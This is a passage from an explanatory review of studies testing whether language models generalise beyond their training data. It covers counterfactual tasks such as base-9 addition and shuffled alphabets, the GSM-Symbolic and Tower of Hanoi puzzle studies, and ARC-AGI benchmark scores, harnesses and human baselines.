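Here R_test is the expected error on the test, R_train is the average error on n training examples, and each error lies between 0 and B. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The inequality then holds for any model, including a perfect one, so the evidence for the thesis has to come from the experiments.

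The models in these experiments received a string of letters and two instructions, and had to write the string after each instruction. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given HUSP and F1 twice, a model should write UHFC and then HUSP. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 correctly wrote UHFC, but then wrote HFCU, the result F2 would produce.

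Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two pretrained language models after fine-tuning them on the task. The table shows how often the whole chain was correct.

| Model | Same combinations as in training (%) | New combination of known operations (%) | One operation new (%) | Both operations new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | 100 | 8.52 | 0 | 0 |
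| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

We can learn little about transformers from the last two columns, because nobody could carry out an operation that neither the training data nor the prompt explains. The new combinations are a valid but severe test. In one version, the training data contained F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, and the test was F2–F2. In those data F1 always follows F2, so a model that applies F1 after every F2, whatever the instruction, makes no training errors. The models got the intermediate string right every time and the final answer wrong almost every time, which is consistent with their having learned that rule.

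Two or three operations are also very few. Moisio and colleagues' networks failed about as badly when they had seen few alternatives, and did much better after seeing dozens. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, accuracy on the missing combination rose to 7 to 9 per cent, but they did not test whether it would keep rising with many more.

They also found that adding a tiny share of examples of a missing combination, around 0.015 per cent, let models learn it quickly. They regard such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. But fine-tuning would also work on a model that had already learned both operations and lacked only evidence that one could follow the other.

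Another experiment does expose a weakness in the written reasoning. Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 were tested on F2 followed by F1. They gave the right answer every time, but always with the wrong intermediate string. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could keep to the order they knew. When the pair included an operation for which order matters, the answers were all wrong too.

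Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on all other lengths tested, and the fine-tuned models, which had learned two-step problems, almost always failed on problems of one or three steps. To vary the format, Zhao and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt. At a noise level of 5 per cent, accuracy fell from 100 to 32 per cent for LLaMA3-8B and to 10 per cent for Qwen3-14B. But some of these edits also changed the problem itself. Deleting one of two instructions, for example, turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, which the models had never seen.

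### New behaviours and new program structures

DataAlchemy uses only a few operations, so it does not show what happens when the training data are varied. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (April 2026), Voigt, Habeck and Giesen trained small transformers on a million formulas from a collection of about seven million. Each formula has one variable and up to six operators, such as addition, division, sine and square root. The model receives 1,000 input–output pairs from a hidden formula and has to write a formula that reproduces them all.

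The researchers measured the similarity of formulas in two ways. Two formulas are close in behaviour if their graphs have similar shapes, and close in structure if they are made of similar fragments, whatever they compute. For each measure, the researchers trained models on formulas from the 80 per cent nearest the centre of the collection, then tested them on unseen formulas from that region and on formulas from the outer 20 per cent.

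| What is new in the outer region | Correct at first attempt, inner region (%) | Correct at first attempt, outer region (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Structure | 18.8 | 13.0 |

New behaviours did not reduce accuracy, but new structures reduced it by about 30 per cent in relative terms. Even with ten attempts per problem, new structures reduced accuracy from 41.6 to 30.5 per cent. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models can use familiar kinds of formula to match unfamiliar curves, but struggle to write unfamiliar kinds of formula.

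Some of the penalty may arise because formulas far from the centre are harder to find, even for a model trained on similar ones. The comparison does not separate this difficulty from novelty. In absolute terms, the models did no worse on new structures than on new behaviours, and the penalty exists because they did better on familiar structures.

Larger models were more accurate, but accuracy rose only with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing power by the same factor. Accuracy on new behaviours kept pace with accuracy on familiar ones, while accuracy on new structures fell further behind. Voigt and colleagues see this as a fundamental bottleneck in the architecture, though networks of two to eight layers are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

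The choice of training data had a clearer effect. A model trained on formulas chosen for their varied behaviour solved 30.5 per cent of test problems chosen in the same way, but only about 10 per cent of those chosen differently. A model whose training data varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19 per cent of each kind. An and Du similarly found that making small transformers deeper hardly affected their accuracy on new combinations of SCAN-style commands, whereas training-data coverage had threshold effects.

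### From small models to large ones

The original SCAN and COGS failures do not carry over to large pretrained models. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a version of GPT-3 trained on code to break SCAN commands into simpler ones and solve those first. With 14 worked examples, it was at least 99 per cent accurate on every SCAN test, including the one with longer outputs. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting it reached only 16 per cent, which suggests that much of the success came from the method of breaking up commands, which the researchers had supplied. SCAN had been public for years, and parts of it may have been in the model's training data.

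According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues found in 2025 that pretrained models had no trouble with COGS sentences whose subjects contain prepositional phrases. But such subjects are common in English text, so the structure was not new to these models. The result fits the view that the small networks failed because of their data, but it does not show how large models cope with structures that are new to them.

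A better test is to remove a structure from natural text before training. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did this in 2024 with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural. Language models trained without any such phrases still partly generalised to them, helped by related phrases such as "the beautiful five days". Moisio and colleagues accept that variety in the training text helped here, but suspect that the close similarity between the two phrases mattered more.

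The network that matched people in Lake and Baroni's study was small and trained for the purpose. They also tested GPT-4, which did worse than people on the same kind of problem, but that model is now several generations old. The type-diversity experiments also used small networks. Repeating them at full scale would require training large models many times on text with particular structures removed.

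Of the controlled studies, only DataAlchemy reproduced its failures in pretrained models. It fine-tuned them intensively, for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples of one narrow task. The result shows that pretraining does not prevent a model from picking up a narrow habit during narrow fine-tuning, but it leaves open what the same models would do if a prompt explained F1 and F2 and asked for a new combination. The models also learned to write a short chain in a fixed form, so the results, like those of Tong and colleagues, may not apply to reasoning models.

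Voigt and colleagues did not test pretrained models or chain-of-thought reasoning. They suggest that large models score above 90 per cent on programming benchmarks because their internet-scale training data contains something close to almost every problem. As evidence, they report that when they tested their own models on formulas from a different distribution, the formulas the models solved were on average closer to the training data than those they failed. Checking this for a leading language model would require its training data, which most developers keep secret.

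## Familiar problems with the details changed

Researchers can test what a language model has learned even when they cannot see its training data. They take a task the model does well and change a detail, so that the right answers differ but the rule stays about as simple. A model that has learned the rule should do nearly as well as before, while one that relies on patterns common in its training data should do worse.

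### Addition in base 9

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the idea to number bases. Someone who can add in base 10 and learns about other bases should be able to add in those too.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is 10. To add 27 and 62, you start on the right with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89.

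In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. To check that the models understood the instruction, they also asked which number comes next in the given base. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
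| Sums, no request for working | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, asked to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sums, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly but could not reliably add in it. It did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the training data probably contain far more examples of them.

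Memorised sums do not fully explain GPT-4's addition either. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to memorise, but 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 83.4 per cent of four-digit sums right in base 10. In base 16 its accuracy fell to 9.1 per cent. It seems to have had a procedure for adding that worked far better in the familiar base.

Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. Those 16 sums could not have given it the answers to 1,000 others, so much of the original drop came from GPT-4 failing to use an ability that a better prompt could bring out. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained even with the 16 examples, and that further examples were helping less and less.

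GPT-4's accuracy also fell in logic, programming and chess. Asked to think step by step, it judged 98.8 per cent of logical conclusions correctly when the premises mostly agreed with common sense, and 82.7 per cent after the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5 per cent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 per cent when the language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent when the researchers swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

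Still, the models did better than guessing on most of the changed tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the changed version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined some transferable reasoning with procedures tied to the usual conditions. They acknowledge that the changed tasks may be slightly harder, since sums in base 9, for example, have more digits on average than sums in base 10.

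All these scores come from 2023 models, none of them reasoning models, so we cannot infer from them how well a 2026 model adds in base 9.

### Letter strings in shuffled alphabets

If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm", because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The problem gets harder if the solver has to adapt the rule, for instance to "iijjkkll", where the last group of letters should change, or to "lkji", where the order is reversed. Psychologists use such problems to study analogy, the ability to see that different things share a structure.

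In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students'. If the students got half the problems right, for example, GPT-3 would get about 64 per cent. Both did worse on problems that required generalising the rule in more ways, and they tended to do badly on the same types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

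Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the tests could not show this, since the internet may contain similar problems. They tried problems that used a shuffled alphabet, written out in the prompt, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, found the same.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the obstacle was counting. To find the letter two places after "v" in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models do badly. They compared people with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, tested with and without the ability to write and run code. The problems required moving either one place along the alphabet (99 people) or two (97 people).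 People did better than GPT-4 without code, but about as well as GPT-4 with code.

GPT-4 with code got 20 of 60 problems wrong when the step was one place and 30 of 60 when it was two. But 23 of those 50 errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one alphabet that begins "x y l k w", for instance, "xklyw" changes to "xylkw". The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar proportion of such errors in people.

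However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of counting. When GPT-4 had no code, Webb and colleagues told it to give only the answer, but when it had code, it usually wrote out a long chain of thought. Either the code or the written reasoning could have produced the improvement. The best evidence for counting comes from ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 used code to measure the gap in only one of them, which was also the only one it got right.

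Lewis and Mitchell then tested 263 people and three models in a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They shuffled 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Ways the rule must stretch | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
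|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| 1 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

(The figures for two and three ways leave out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's figure for one.)

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the alphabet was changed, especially to symbols. The models could generally name the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, so trouble with counting is unlikely to explain every failure. On the hardest problems, people and models both did poorly whatever the alphabet.

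Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues had invented digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the last cell. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to other cells. People scored 71.5 per cent on the original grids and 77.1 per cent on the changed ones, but GPT-4's score fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent, even though it could locate the blank in all nine positions. A likely reason is that in the original format the missing number is the next item in the text. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected people's scores or GPT-4's.

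Nobody seems to have repeated these tests thoroughly on current models. Donvito and Lieto (2026) report in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* that the literature contains no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor tasks. Lewis and Mitchell also deliberately left out reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompts, so their scores describe older models that had to answer straight away.

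### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved nearly all of them, but the problems had been public for years. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of them into templates. In one, a woman has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z rings, then buys a tube of balls that brings her total to t toys. The number of balls is t − x − y − z, whatever the values. The team made 50 versions of each problem with different names and numbers, creating 50 tests of 100 questions each.

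Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied across the 50 tests. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o's score barely fell, but some small open models lost several percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning formally.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that much of this variation is what chance would produce. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of

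√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 3 percentage points, so it would usually score between 84 and 96 per cent even if its ability never changed. The score on the 100 original questions is just as uncertain, so for most individual models the drop was too small to rule out chance. The numbers in the new questions also tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

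Most models' scores fell on the new versions, which is better evidence than a fall in any single model's score. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to contain easy numbers, every model would have scored worse on the new versions.

These objections hardly affect the team's second experiment, in which they added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Several models subtracted the five and answered 185. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17.5 percentage points, and that of the worst-affected model fell by about 65, drops far too large to be due to chance.

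The models may have failed because school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader might reasonably assume that every number matters. The team tried to rule this out by putting worked solutions in the prompt, including solutions to problems with similar distractions, but most models still failed. The team did not test people, so it is unclear how many would also have subtracted the small kiwis.

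The results cover models available in 2024. Some later systems have solved problems in research mathematics, so changing the numbers in a school problem is unlikely to lower their accuracy much. Ignoring misleading details is a different skill, and success on hard problems without such details is weak evidence of it.

### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025 another team at Apple, with several of the same members, kept the rules of puzzles fixed and changed their size. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks, but n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In river crossing, pairs of people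 must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left together. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

On small puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell steeply at around eight disks and was about zero by ten. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

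Failure also depended on the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing problems are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer. One is that the models ran out of room to write the moves. The other is that some of the river-crossing problems had no solution.

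Some arithmetic helps to assess the objection about room for the output. Suppose each move takes about ten tokens to write and, as in the study, one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong. The last two columns show how often a model would get every move right if its chance of error were the same on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | All correct, 1 error in 1,000 moves (%) | All correct, 1 error in 200 moves (%) |
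|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97 | 86 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 | 0 |

The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens, a limit that makes 15 disks impossible but cannot explain failure at eight or ten. A small chance of error on each move is a better explanation. A model that gets 199 of every 200 moves right would still appear to collapse between five and ten disks, with no sudden change in how it works. But a constant error rate does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

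Lawsen was right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' failure to solve these puzzles as an error. The results for those puzzles are therefore not evidence, but the results for three pairs still count, because three pairs can cross.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing problems, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. That many pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and then repeating one short routine is enough. Such a problem may be easier than getting three pairs across in a boat that holds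 two people.

Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program for 15 disks. This shows that they can state the general rule, although programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), a small language model made the moves itself. Each call to the model produced one move from the current position, and several calls voted on each move. The system solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide up the work, but the result shows that a system built on language models can carry out a procedure of this length.

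The claim that survived the replies is narrower than the original title suggests. A 2025 reasoning model working alone made too many mistakes to carry out a long procedure reliably, even when it could describe the procedure and had room to finish. *seqBench* (2025), an adjustable-difficulty test of sequential reasoning, reports that GPT-5 failed in the same pattern as earlier models. None of these results covers a model released in 2026. The closest current evidence is Wen and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 and competing models still make mistakes when they copy long strings, which suggests that errors in long, repetitive output persist.

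### What a drop can show

If accuracy drops because a model relies on frequent patterns, it should drop further when the changed version of a task is rarer. Some of Wu and colleagues' results fit this well. Among altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on one that guitarists often use. When the researchers changed the directions on a map, GPT-4 placed objects correctly 71 per cent of the time with north and south swapped, but only 9 per cent with the whole map rotated 180 degrees. The swap may have been familiar, because some plotting software has a vertical axis that runs downwards.

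Models can also score well while relying on familiar cases. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models five examples of a rule for changing lists of numbers. The rule might turn [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41 per cent of the time but got 68 per cent of new cases right. The models did better when a new case closely resembled one of the examples, as we would expect if they were adjusting the nearest example. However, failing to state a rule does not prove that a learner lacks it, since most people follow grammatical rules that they could not state.

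If the drop occurs because the model lacks an auxiliary skill, supplying that skill should remove the drop. Webb and colleagues tried this with code. A cleaner test would let the model reason in writing in both conditions.

A flaw in the test can lower accuracy even when the model is not at fault, as the impossible river crossings did. Researchers can catch some flaws by giving the same problems to people, who also do worse on unfamiliar versions. In Webb and colleagues' reply, people made more errors when they had to move two places along the alphabet instead of one. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people did well with symbols on the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell substantially when they also had to extend the rule. Wu and colleagues expect that people could overcome most such difficulties with enough time, but they did not test this. The Apple studies also have no human scores,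 and few people would write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

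## Abstract puzzles: models compared with people

Several of the studies above had no human scores to compare with the models'. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published a set of visual puzzles for comparing machines with people. The best models now score highly on those puzzles and on the two harder series that followed, so the dispute is now about how the models find their answers and how much practice they needed.

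### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In his view, skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can buy it with practice or built-in knowledge. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat every grandmaster, but it needed far more games than any of them did. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula takes the average of

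G / (P + E)

over the tasks that a learner masters. G stands for how hard it is to generalise from practice to the test, P for the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, and E for the experience it gets. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet designed a test that keeps P and E small.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a test made up of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rules use only basic notions, such as objects, small numbers and simple spatial relations, which people have without schooling. People see the grids as pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour.

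In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes, one above another. The second grid contains the same shapes without the top and bottom ones. The shapes vary in size, colour and number, so the solver has to ignore those features and attend to position. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve the puzzle and state their rule. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing the smallest shapes, which did not fit all the examples.

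### Scores and human baselines

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs three versions of the test. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes how people did on the first two, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives recent model scores on them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
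| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97 and 98 (two testers) | 54 (best competition entry, 2024); 76 to 88 (preview of o3, late 2024); 97.5 (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 24 (best competition entry, 2025); 90.4 (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can solve every game | 0.4 (GPT-5.5); 7.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol); 30.2 (Claude Opus 5); 62.7 or 99.9 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

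The human baselines are not average scores. Only two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A larger study by Solim LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged 64 per cent on a public set that was, if anything, easier. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept it if at least two solved it. A puzzle could therefore stay in the set even if eight out of ten people failed it, so a typical person would not score 100 per cent.

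The competition scores are also hard to compare with the other scores. Entrants had to run their programs offline with limited computing power, whereas the foundation tested models such as o3 and Opus 5 through their makers' own servers. That difference accounts for part of the jump from 24 to 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes relative to that baseline, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that it solved half the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official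 logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but some gap between the average tester and the baseline is to be expected, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up.

### One model with two scores

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the same games and the same network in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and carries forward only what is in them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation grows long, replaces earlier material with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The table gives Astra's scores on the hidden games at each reasoning effort setting.

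| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Once Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, the effort setting hardly mattered. When it couldn't, it scored 34 points lower at the maximum setting than it did with its reasoning kept and the setting at "none". The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

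OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

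Press reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made this comparison too and points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it treats them all alike, and it expects a future general intelligence to succeed under those conditions. But the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human testers, who had no scratch pad but kept their train of thought between moves.

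In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra's notes show that it turned each game into a compact set of symbols for objects, rules and planned moves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was matching the games to stored solutions. The result covers only experience within a game, whereas Chollet's ratio would also count everything the model learned in training. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

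PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that newer models have since overtaken one another on a general index. But strong models' ARC-AGI-3 scores in the adapter are now too close to 100 per cent to distinguish between them.

### What raised the scores

The largest change came with reasoning models. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, got 14.6 per cent of the grids right from text, while o3 got 77.1 per cent. The preview of o3 also did better with more reasoning, scoring 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 88 per cent at high effort.

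Test-time training changes the network's weights for each puzzle. In a typical version, the program hides one of the example pairs and trains the network to predict it from the others. It then does the same with rotated and recoloured copies before attempting the test grid. The 2024 competition entry that reached 54 per cent combined this with a fine-tuned language model and a large supply of altered puzzles. Its success suggests that a few steps of further training often allowed the network to infer a rule that it had not inferred from the examples in the prompt alone.

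Some very small networks have also done well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which ARC Prize gave its first paper award in 2025, has about 7 million parameters. It applies the same two transformer layers repeatedly, each time revising a draft answer and a separate record of its working. This makes it similar to the looped transformers that researchers train on addition. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, another prizewinner, has no pretraining. It trains a network on a single puzzle, looking for the puzzle's shortest description, and solved 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Solvers evidently don't need pretraining on internet text to do the easier puzzles, but so far only large models have done well on the harder ones.

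### Practice and novelty

The hidden puzzles are new to the model but of a familiar type. Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles, and other researchers have released programs that generate as many similar ones as a developer wants. Practising on these increases E, the experience term in Chollet's ratio, but a percentage score doesn't take that practice into account. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it.

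Beger and colleagues looked for signs of such practice in GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit in the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark and 1 with a question mark. The digits only encode colours, so the puzzles were unchanged, but accuracy was substantially lower in both runs on both sets. The team infers that models have adapted to the usual code by training on ARC puzzles. That is likely, but the experiment was preliminary and there are other possible explanations. Grids of digits are common in all kinds of data, and a model may split unusual symbols into tokens less conveniently.

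Such adaptation may matter less for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that an entrant in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, so the hidden games are probably not near copies of the public ones. But keeping the test games secret does not stop a developer from training a model on thousands of invented games of the same general sort. The human testers were not beginners either, since many adults have played video games for years. Models and people differ in how much of this experience they have, and nobody has measured the difference well enough to put numbers into Chollet's formula.

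### The rules behind the right answers

Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid, because a correct grid does not show which rule produced it. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 tasks covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. They gave the tasks to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as text and as images, with and without the use of Python. They compared the results with data from an earlier study in which people had solved the same tasks as images.

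With text input and without using code, o3 got 77.1 per cent of the grids right, Gemini 66.0 and Claude 60.2. People got 73.0 per cent. Claude would have scored 72.5 per cent if the team had accepted grids with formatting errors such as stray brackets.

The team then sorted the rules by hand. Intended rules captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the examples in some other way, and wrong rules did not fit them. The table covers the runs with text and code, where o3's accuracy was slightly lower. The last three columns divide up the correct grids only.

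| | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| People (images) | 73.0 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at about 7 per cent, but their total includes the 19 per cent of people's rules that were too unclear to classify. The table leaves those out, which raises the human figure to about 9 per cent, a third of o3's.

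Ranking the models by accuracy also gives a different result from ranking them by their grasp of the concepts. Across all 480 tasks, including those with incorrect grids, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule about 57 per cent of the time, although o3's grid accuracy was 20 percentage points higher. Claude often found the rule but applied it incorrectly.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used. The team checked this by comparing each rule with the grid that came with it, and the two matched in more than 90 per cent of cases. But when the team ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55 per cent of them. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model can or cannot abstract.

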